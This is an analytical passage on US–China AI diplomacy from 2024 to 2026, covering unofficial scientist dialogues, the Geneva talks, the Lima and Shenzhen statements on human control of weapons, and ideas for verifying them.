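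Some ideas from the AI dialogues can be traced just as clearly. The World Economic Forum (2025), though not a government, credits IDAIS and its Beijing statement with exploring a concept similar to its own "behavioural red lines". Singer's three proposals to the British foreign secretary in October 2024 came from the Venice statement, so that text reached an adviser's memo within weeks, but nothing in the Chinese readout of the later British–Chinese talks resembles the proposals. The Singapore Consensus, which a government organised, cites unofficial research by Bucknall and colleagues for the term "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rivals can safely share. Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both texts, and two of Bucknall's other co-authors are from the Safe AI Forum.

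The scientists also met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues and presented their statements. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", though this is the organisers' own account. In July 2025 Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. These meetings don't show whether the officials acted on what they heard.

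It is much harder to say whether the dialogues influenced China's leaders. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American group that campaigns for limits on AI, quotes Xi Jinping calling that year for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. According to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the conference's chair also wanted AI to always remain under human control. The Venice signatories had asked for emergency preparations two years earlier. But Chinese officials also use the terms "early warning" and "emergency response" for floods and epidemics, and a 2007 law on emergencies is organised around them. China's leaders also have their own advisers. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned three months later that self-improving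 AI systems could escape human control.

Some ideas may also have passed from China to the talks. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed yellow warning lines below the red ones in July 2024, two months before the Venice signatories called for early-warning thresholds. Western companies already had similar schemes, so Zhou and the signatories may both have borrowed from those. An action plan from the 2025 Shanghai conference included a global framework for sharing information about threats, and the London signatories asked for something similar nine months later.

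The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 also resembles earlier proposals. The Venice signatories wanted incident reporting, and in July 2025 Concordia AI held a workshop in Shanghai on crisis coordination with Carnegie, two Tsinghua centres and two groups from Oxford. The workshop may have influenced the governments, but its ideas are hard to trace because participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear without revealing who said it. A rise in AI-enabled cyberattacks also gave both governments their own reason to want a channel.

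There is fairly good evidence so far that unofficial talks provide vocabulary and personal contacts for official ones, but only weak evidence that they influence decisions. No decision can yet be traced to the dialogues as clearly as Khrushchev's offer can be traced to Pugwash.

### Who takes part, and who can travel

One objection is that the participants are unrepresentative. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended in Beijing, told Silicon UK that he found "remarkable agreement" on safety, but the organisers had not invited sceptics. The same Chinese participants also appear in other initiatives. For example, Yao, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI's Brian Tse all signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. Defenders can reply that a small group is enough to develop a proposal, and that Singapore has since brought in many more companies.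 But neither series can show how many Chinese scientists share these fears.

Chinese participants also depend on the state to varying degrees. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, credit prominent experts with creating the China AI Safety and Development Association, and a Chinese official has confirmed that the association had government support. These ties give the scientists access to people in power, which is much of the reason to talk to them, but also make it hard to know whether a signature reflects private belief or official permission. Official permission would still be informative, since it suggests that Beijing can tolerate the position. The best example is the London statement, whose signatories wanted some releases of open-weight models delayed, although China's delegate at Bletchley had defended open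 release.

Critics can add that the statements bind nobody. The signatories are therefore free to be specific, and the Beijing red lines are far more precise than anything China has signed at a summit. The signatories can also demand international audits and trade penalties without having to pay for either. In the two-state game, their promises are cheap talk. Their technical arguments are more useful because a government can have its own experts check them.

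Finally, security rules keep some people away and make others cautious. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and in March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Leaders of both had signed IDAIS statements. The listing still allows conversation and the exchange of published research, but sharing unpublished technical details may require a licence. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may ask academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the list of controlled goods. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers linked to institutions it associates with the Chinese military. The Chinese government reportedly advised leading AI researchers in early 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States.

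The five IDAIS meetings and the two in Singapore were all held outside the United States. This spares Chinese guests an American visa application, though the organisers may have had other reasons for their choices. It also makes attendance less convenient for officials in Washington, and there is no published record of the dialogues briefing senior American officials as they have briefed Chinese ones.

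## The US–China government talks in Geneva, May 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks six months earlier at a summit in California. Unofficial talks may have helped produce that agreement. A participant in an unofficial meeting in Thailand told DefenseScoop (2024) that AI would probably not have been on the summit's list of results without such dialogues, which had made officials on both sides comfortable enough to recommend it to their leaders. Participants have an interest in crediting their own talks, but the claim is plausible because officials seldom bring an unfamiliar technical subject to a president.

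The Geneva meeting produced no agreement, and no second round followed under Biden or in 2025.

### What the presidents had agreed

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, and their governments described the result differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed a need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the talks under "dialogue and cooperation" and does not mention risk. Xi named AI, along with climate change, as a field for mutually beneficial cooperation. He also complained that American export controls deprived the Chinese people of "their right to development", and asked for steps to lift the sanctions. Each delegation could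 therefore go to Geneva believing that the presidents had approved its agenda.

Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written before the talks, noted the difference in wording and warned that the channel could become a "ritual airing of grievances". It predicted that Chinese complaints about chips and American complaints about surveillance would produce no progress.

Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the meeting. American officials set out its limits the day before. One official ruled out technical collaboration and joint frontier research and said that "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The Americans wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and expected no concrete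 results, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). They also planned to object to the Chinese military's growing use of AI.

The Chinese side wanted the United States to reverse its tightening limits on technology and proposed joint AI research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The Americans had publicly refused both requests before the talks began.

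### Two readouts of one meeting

The Japan Times (2024) reported roughly nine officials on each side. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House National Security Council, led the Americans with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation, which included people from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

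The American account is the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang's department posted the Chinese account on WeChat, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published it in Chinese and English.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
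| Mandate | The presidents' wish for experts to address the risks of advanced AI | The presidents' "important consensus" in San Francisco |
| Views exchanged | Approaches to AI safety and risk management | Risks, governance, and measures to help AI serve the economy and society |
| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy, so that all countries can benefit | Beneficial, safe and fair, and centred on people |
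| International rules | A "global consensus", with no forum named | A global framework and standards, with the UN in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| What comes next | The United States sees a need for open lines of communication | Both sides will carry out the presidents' consensus |

The two accounts overlap on the mandate, the friendly tone, the exchange of national approaches and the benefits of AI for development. Only the Americans mention competition, which they hoped to manage responsibly, and only the Chinese mention the United Nations. The Chinese text also attributes to both sides the view that AI brings opportunities as well as risks, while the American text gives only the United States' positions.

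PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* noted that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. The newsletter Geopolitechs guessed that she meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, subjects that would also matter to American voters in an election year. It translated the Chinese complaint as "restrictions and pressure". *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), in the state-run Global Times, uses "restrictions and suppression"; "suppression" is closer to the Chinese word, *daya*.

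Neither readout mentions loss of control, biological or nuclear weapons, the testing of models, or a date for another meeting, but the delegations may still have discussed these subjects. The Japan Times reported that officials from both countries stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer.

### What participants said two years later

Four people who attended the meeting described it to the Los Angeles Times in May 2026. They said the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned to export controls.

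The "high hopes" fit poorly with what American officials told reporters in 2024, when they were careful to promise nothing, and two years without a second meeting may have affected how people remember the talks. But Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, published in the months after the talks, gives much the same account. It reported that China had resisted American efforts to separate AI risks from export controls, and that many Chinese experts saw the risks as abstract or distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

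China had endorsed a warning about frontier AI by signing the Bletchley Declaration six months before Geneva, but it evidently did not want its officials to discuss the details with the United States.

### Who should have been in the room

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the failure partly on who was sent. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, make the same complaint. This is a little unfair to the Chinese delegation, because four of its agencies deal with technology or the economy at home, and one of them, the Cyberspace Administration, had issued China's rules on generative AI. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that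 the meeting focused on military applications, which is hard to reconcile with two lists of participants that include no defence officials.

The difference in leadership was real, though. Geopolitechs noted that China had chosen the foreign ministry department that manages relations with the United States over the arms control department, which negotiates on global AI governance. The newsletter concluded that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of the US–China relationship, much like talks on climate change, and saw AI safety as secondary. Wang Yi's account of the relationship supports this. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), he said that the key was to rely on "the guidance of the two heads of state". On that view, Yang was well suited to lead the Geneva talks because his job was to carry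 out what the presidents had agreed.

Better preparation could have fixed some of this. The two governments had six months to exchange lists of participants and arrange separate sessions, so that the Cyberspace Administration's staff could have met people who test models while the diplomats talked about diplomacy. But a different leader would not have been enough. The head of the arms control department chaired China's talks with Britain in May 2025, and the Chinese readout of that meeting is no more specific about frontier AI. Beijing's preference can also change. Quartz (2026) reported in July 2026 that China now wanted technical engagement rather than political talks in a revived dialogue.

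### Chips and the right to development

American officials thought Beijing was linking two separate subjects, chip export controls and AI governance, but the Chinese sources treat them as one. In January 2024, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, two researchers at Tsinghua University, published a list of possible topics for the dialogue, which appears in English as CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. The list puts avoiding "the misuse of export control tools" in the same sentence as fighting terrorism and identifying AI-generated video. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, in the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), calls for giving equal weight to development and security. If AI governance covers development as much as security, chips belong on the agenda of any meeting about it, and Americans who refuse to discuss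 them are narrowing the subject.

China also had a tactical reason to bring up chips. The United States had asked to talk about extreme risks, and China would have wasted some leverage by agreeing without getting anything in return.

According to Singer, the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024 and should do so again. A good argument for his position is that the United States could not take chips back once it had delivered them, while China could abandon its safety commitments and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of safety talks altogether. They also say the Americans must not use the talks to limit what Chinese models can do.

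Preparation could not have removed this obstacle, since the two governments wanted opposite things, but it might have moved the dispute to another forum. The White House's readout from Woodside lists export control enforcement among the subjects for regular working-level consultations, so Chinese officials could have complained there, at least about how Washington applied the rules. Yet the American delegation to Geneva included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. They may have gone because the department also housed the American AI safety institute, but with them present, it was unsurprising that the Chinese side raised chips. The American complaint about Chinese misuse of AI took the talks towards the other dead end that Brookings had predicted.

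### The fear of a trap

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Project Syndicate reported that in 2024 many Chinese experts saw the American negotiating strategy as a gambit to lock China into second place. Xi had told Biden at Woodside that stifling China's technological progress was "nothing but a move to contain" its development.

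The suspicion is understandable. The leading country may propose limits for everyone because it fears the technology or because it wants to stay ahead, and others can't tell which from the proposal alone. The United States had tightened its chip export controls in October 2023. Shortly before the Geneva meeting, Reuters reported that the Biden administration was also planning to restrict Chinese access to the most advanced American AI models.

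According to Geopolitechs, Chinese officials and companies also doubted that the Americans would or could regulate their own industry, because the United States relied on voluntary commitments and on an executive order that the next president might cancel. Donald Trump did cancel it on his first day in office in January 2025. Chinese companies already had legal duties to label AI-generated content, check where training data came from and assess their models' safety. A limit that bound only China would have been a trap in effect, even if the Americans had not intended one.

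Americans have a similar fear. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins concessions, and Washington later regrets the agreement. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity deal.

More meetings beforehand would not have removed the suspicion of a trap, because a government setting one would also offer reassurance. It might have helped if the United States had proposed binding itself first, or had requested information instead of restraint. American officials said they planned to exchange views on risks in Geneva, which was already close to a request for information, but their Chinese counterparts seem to have understood it as the first step towards limits.

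### What each side meant by AI risk

The American briefings emphasised "advanced systems", while Xi's governance initiative lists a wider range of dangers. It opposes using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' politics, and it warns of misuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs. On this view, American technology can itself be one of the risks. The two sides may also misunderstand each other because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes to discuss a model's safety may expect a different conversation from a Chinese official who agrees to discuss *anquan*.

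Wang and Zhu were unconvinced that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, an idea they wrote had "a certain color of science fiction and romanticism". They still thought that China and the United States should respond to the concern, to meet international expectations. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Americans at expert meetings its author attended kept asking whether China took existential risks seriously, by which they meant mainly AI's role in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most of the Chinese experts wanted to talk about their country's right to develop AI. The newsletter's author thought the world might agree on strict rules for such risks, but that researchers first needed to prove the risks existed.

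Preparation could have reduced this obstacle more than any other. Andrew Yao and other prominent Chinese scientists had signed the Beijing statement on red lines only two months earlier, but the Chinese delegation consisted of officials. If Yao had explained the danger to his own government's representatives in a semi-official session before the main one, it would have been harder to call the subject an American obsession. An agreed glossary would also have helped.

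How much a better briefing would have changed depends on whether the Chinese officials meant what they said. Sullivan thinks they did. In his view, Chinese leaders were less preoccupied than Americans with AI that matches human abilities across the board and more interested in spreading existing AI through the economy, so loss of control seemed irrelevant to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts Chinese claims of indifference. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China is behind because its laboratories lack computing power, not because it chose another path. If Remler is right, the indifference was partly a bargaining position, and a better briefing would not have changed it.

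Singer believes views in China have changed since then. He cites Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, called the results similar to his own company's.

### Why there was no second round

Both governments seemed willing to continue at first. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, said the United States was interested in further dialogue and suggested that the two countries exchange information on how they were aligning frontier systems with human values. Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing in late August. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024) mentions a discussion of next steps on "AI safety and risk", but not a second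 round. A month later the Chinese scholar Peng (2024), in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, still described the first round as a good beginning.

A second round of talks never took place. Neither government published a reason, but the timing of the US election may explain it. Biden had withdrawn from the presidential race in July, the election was in November, and Beijing had little to gain from showing its position to officials who would soon be out of office. A week after the Geneva meeting, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

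In 2025 the reluctance was mostly American. Sullivan said he had urged the incoming team to take up the dialogue, but that its approach was "far more laissez-faire" and it did not seem interested. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth and nothing followed, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which Remler co-wrote. So the channel lapsed because it had no fixed schedule and the new administration saw no use for it, not because of a quarrel over chips or Taiwan. The administration's view changed only in the spring of 2026, when a powerful American model alarmed both governments.

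### Failure or groundwork

Singer concludes that the dialogue "failed to deliver meaningful progress". Others credit it with the presidents' agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, reached in Lima six months later. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the later agreement as a product of the 2024 dialogue. The Biden administration made the same connection in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), where the passage containing the nuclear statement begins "Building on a candid and constructive dialogue on AI".

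Some independent evidence supports this. In January 2024 Wang and Zhu thought the major AI powers were unlikely to agree soon on AI's role in strategic decisions, and noted that the United States had dropped the nuclear point from its declaration on military AI. Ten months later the two presidents agreed on that point, so diplomacy in between probably achieved something. The Japan Times report suggests that the Geneva delegations at least touched on the subject.

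The State Department was pressing China on nuclear decisions before the Geneva meeting. The outgoing administration also had reason to present its AI diplomacy as a success. CNAS attributes the Lima agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy", which included the one-day meeting in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander add that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each had its own reasons for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons.

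The Geneva talks may therefore deserve a small share of the credit for the nuclear commitment in Lima, and Singer's verdict still stands on frontier AI. The Americans did learn that Beijing would not readily discuss loss of control separately from chips, though Xi had already told Biden most of that at Woodside. The nuclear commitment was easier to reach than anything on the American agenda in Geneva. Its principle was already American policy, so it could hardly be a way to hold China back, and nobody had to believe that AI might escape human control to accept it.

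## The US–China statements on human control of weapons, 2024 and 2026

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi made a one-sentence commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. In 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi that covers military action in general. Both concern who makes military decisions, and neither includes a way to check that a government is complying.

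### The Lima sentence

According to the readout from the White House (2024), the presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same sentence, with "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

The sentence does not mention AI, although both readouts put it in a passage about AI. Journalists added the mention in their reports. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) said that people "and not artificial intelligence" should make the decisions, and the Los Angeles Times later wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Neither readout contains that promise, which would be far broader because command and control includes the satellites, radars,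 computers and radio links used to reach a decision and carry it out.

The American readout also says the presidents wanted military AI developed "in a prudent and responsible manner", but the first Chinese readout omits this. A few hours later the ministry issued a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes it. Beijing evidently accepted the point but did not rush to publicise it.

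The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recalled earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant China towards the nuclear statement. WUTC (2024) reported that China had never made the statement before. Two months earlier, China had declined to support a text with a similar line at the military AI summit in Seoul. When a reporter in Lima asked Jake Sullivan how Beijing's position had moved, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to a White House (2024) transcript. Sullivan did not give this as a reason, but China may have preferred to make the concession to an American president in person, as part of managing the relationship.

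The three Western nuclear powers had made their own pledges in 2022. The United States promised in its nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain promised that human political control of its weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". France joined both countries in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which used wording close to the American review's. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to say something similar.

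The Lima sentence covers only the decision, while the American and joint texts also cover the actions that inform it and carry it out.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for *super intelligence*, the Trump administration's term for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two more versions from the same interview: that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

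The first of these three rules applies to every military decision involving AI, the second only to major actions, and the third only to the moment of launch. If a general sends out a thousand drones that then choose their own targets, the operation would satisfy the third rule because a human was involved in launching it, but the drones' later decisions would break the first.

Bessent attended the talks, according to the list of delegates in 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". In the longer Chinese-language account republished by the Cyberspace Administration of China, Trump names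 super intelligence as a field for cooperation. Neither account mentions military uses.

The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reported that Xi had used almost the same phrase at the White House two months earlier. Bessent may therefore have given a military meaning to something Xi says regularly. Or the leaders may have discussed weapons separately, and Beijing chose not to publish that discussion. The public accounts fit both explanations.

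Trump's remarks were vaguer. At the White House on 20 November, he announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, 張 reported in *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*. He was speaking about AI in general, but if he and Xi had not defined those limits, they probably had not defined "major" or "involved" either. The list of delegates includes no defence official from either side.

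### What such a sentence commits a state to

A readout is one government's account of a meeting, and the other side does not sign it. A state can sometimes bind itself without a signature. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that public statements by France's president and ministers had bound France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the statements showed a clear intention to be bound. That intention would be hard to find in the Lima statement, which affirms a "need". It is better understood as a political promise, which a government can drop with some embarrassment. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out.

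A government that keeps the promise can't build a system that decides by itself to start a nuclear war. It can still add warheads, strike first, and use AI in the rest of its nuclear forces, and it doesn't have to tell the other side anything.

The sentence also does not specify which human must have control. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, once its sensors had detected nuclear explosions and communication with Moscow had been lost, the final decision would have passed to a few officers in a bunker. Because those officers were human, Perimeter could probably have met the Lima standard.

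### From a warning to a launch

A nuclear response to an apparent attack would go through roughly five stages. AI could enter most of them without breaching the Lima sentence.

| Stage | What happens | What AI could do within the words |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track the missiles | Sort the signals and discard apparent false alarms |
| Analysis | Officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and who launched it | Combine the signals with intelligence and estimate the probability of an attack |
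| Advice | Commanders brief the leader on the options and the time left | Predict the enemy's next moves, rank the options and recommend one |
| Order | The leader decides | Nothing that replaces the leader's choice |
| Launch | Crews confirm that the order is genuine and fire | Transmit the order, assign targets and, arguably, fire once the order arrives |

Only the fourth stage is plainly off limits, but the earlier stages can determine what the leader decides. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. If software had done his job and passed the warning up as genuine, the Soviet leader would still have decided whether to launch, which would have satisfied the Lima sentence.

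Some invented numbers show how a machine's estimate can mislead the person in control. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000. In quiet times the chance of an attack on a given night might be one in a million. Over a million nights there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so when the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

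0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

A leader who hears only that the system is 99 per cent accurate could badly misunderstand what an alarm means. In a grave crisis, where the chance of an attack that night might be one in a hundred, the same alarm would be right about 99 per cent of the time. How far to trust the alarm depends almost entirely on how likely an attack was beforehand, which is a political judgment that no sensor can supply. A leader who leaves that judgment to the software has handed over much of the decision, even if the leader still formally makes it.

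American commanders plan to use AI in the early stages. Weeks before Lima, General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. His position is compatible with the Lima sentence and with every row of the table except perhaps the last.

### A conventional strike

Bessent's account also covers conventional weapons, which armies use far more often than nuclear ones. For example, an air force might want to destroy an enemy's air-defence launchers. One program searches satellite and drone images and finds 180 likely launchers, and another matches each to a missile. An officer approves the strikes, and each missile selects its exact aiming point on arrival.

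If the officer has an hour, she has 20 seconds for each target. She is "involved" whether she studies every image or approves the whole list at once. She might instead give a group of drones an area and a time limit and let them attack whatever they recognise as a launcher, or only watch, with a button to stop them. Bessent's statement leaves open which of these would be enough. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is hardly clearer, since it calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. In UN talks, China has narrowly defined the weapons it objects to. Among other features, they must be impossible to stop once they have started.

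"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of deaths, the importance of the target or the risk of a wider war, and these measures can conflict. One drone that sinks a coastguard ship near Taiwan uses little explosive but might start a war, while a thousand automatic strikes on single vehicles might each count as minor. Some threshold is still necessary, because both countries' warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles when a sailor would be too slow, and neither navy is likely to give up these guns.

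Armed forces on both sides want to make decisions faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to act before its opponents can. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Frudd (2026) noted in *Bessent* that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Both programmes could proceed without violating anything Bessent described.

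### Whether the statements are worth having

There are reasons to discount the Lima statement. Sullivan himself saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, so the promise did not prevent anything that was about to happen. Leaders have their own reasons for keeping that control, especially in China, where the Communist Party closely guards its command of the armed forces. In the two-state game, the promise is no evidence of a government's intentions, since one planning to automate its retaliation in secret would have said the same thing.

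A promise that both sides want to keep needs less checking, but their wishes could change. A government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might begin to find automatic retaliation attractive, as some Soviet planners did. The promise would matter most then, and the other side would have no way to know whether it still held.

Sullivan's defence was that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". A public statement could also make it harder for a government to change its mind later. Officials who oppose an automated system can cite what their president said, and a government that departs from the statement will have to explain itself to other countries if they find out. This benefit therefore depends partly on verification, which the statements lack. Vague wording also makes a departure easier to defend. A government accused of breaking the Shenzhen understanding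 could answer that a human had been involved, and China could add that its own readout contains no such agreement.

There is little sign that Lima led to further talks on nuclear weapons and AI. VOV World reported at the time that it was unclear whether any would follow, and the official AI dialogue lapsed within months. In the Los Angeles Times, Sullivan later called Lima "a breaking of the seal". Leaders returned to the subject in Shenzhen, but by then the two countries, alarmed by a powerful American model, had set up a new AI dialogue. That explains the revival better than the 2024 statement does.

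On the public evidence, human control of weapons is one of the few AI subjects that Beijing has not made conditional on access to chips, which gives the statements an advantage over the other American proposals. In Lima, Xi complained about export controls but agreed to the sentence on nuclear weapons anyway. The United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and if Bessent is right, Xi still agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions.

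### Making the promises checkable

Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. Monitoring would be hard even if both governments acted in good faith. Paul Scharre and other analysts of military AI have pointed out that a drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that does not, because the difference is in the software. An inspector would have to read the code, and the owner could change it after the inspection.

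The two sides could first agree on what a violation is. Liao complained that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a war. American and Chinese officers could work through invented scenarios together, such as the strike on the launchers, and mark the points at which a person must act, without having to reveal anything about real weapons. Each side would learn how the other understands "involved", but not whether the other's forces behave that way.

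Another proposal is for each government to describe where people are involved in its actual chain of command, such as a requirement that two officers act to launch a missile. Some of this information is already public in the United States. Further detail soon becomes dangerous, because an enemy who knows how a launch order is transmitted also knows where to interrupt it. The risk would be greater for China, whose arsenal is smaller and depends more on secrecy to survive. Each side could instead have independent experts review its own nuclear systems and report only that the review took place. This would protect the details, but the other side would have to trust that government's word.

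Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more technical method in 2013, for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It would work roughly like this:

1. Each weapon system keeps a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and when she gave the order.
2. A computer turns the record into a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record.
3. The state keeps the record secret and sends only the hash to an international body.
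4. If a dispute arises later, the state can open the record to inspectors, who check it against the hash.

This would show that nobody had rewritten the record after the attack, but not that the record was true when the system made it or that the state had sent a hash for every attack. An officer who approved 180 targets without looking would leave much the same record as one who had considered each. Checking the records after a nuclear launch would be too late.

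Domestic law may be a more practical route. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the American military adopts AI, Frudd reported, though Congress has not passed them. If it did, its committees could question commanders under oath and examine classified systems that Chinese inspectors will never see. China could observe some of this oversight, but the United States would have nothing similar to observe in China, because the legislature there does not supervise the military independently.

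The two governments could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing without any of these mechanisms. Xinhua reported that they had agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the plan included one of Bessent's three versions in both English and Chinese, it would at least establish which one China had accepted.

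## The US–China dialogue and incident channel of 2026

Official US–China talks on AI lapsed after a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The United States returned to them two years later, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an *incident channel* for telling each other about dangerous AI events. In late November it was still unclear how the channel would work.

### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

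In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public so that hackers could not exploit it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Both governments could easily understand this danger. Banks and hospitals in China and the United States run much of the same software, so a model that is good at breaking into it threatens both countries, whoever owns the model. Chinese officials had shown little interest in runaway AI in Geneva, but they could worry about a criminal gang using Mythos without believing in that risk. Anthropic's warning was also fairly credible because the company gave up revenue by holding back its best product, although it gained some publicity.

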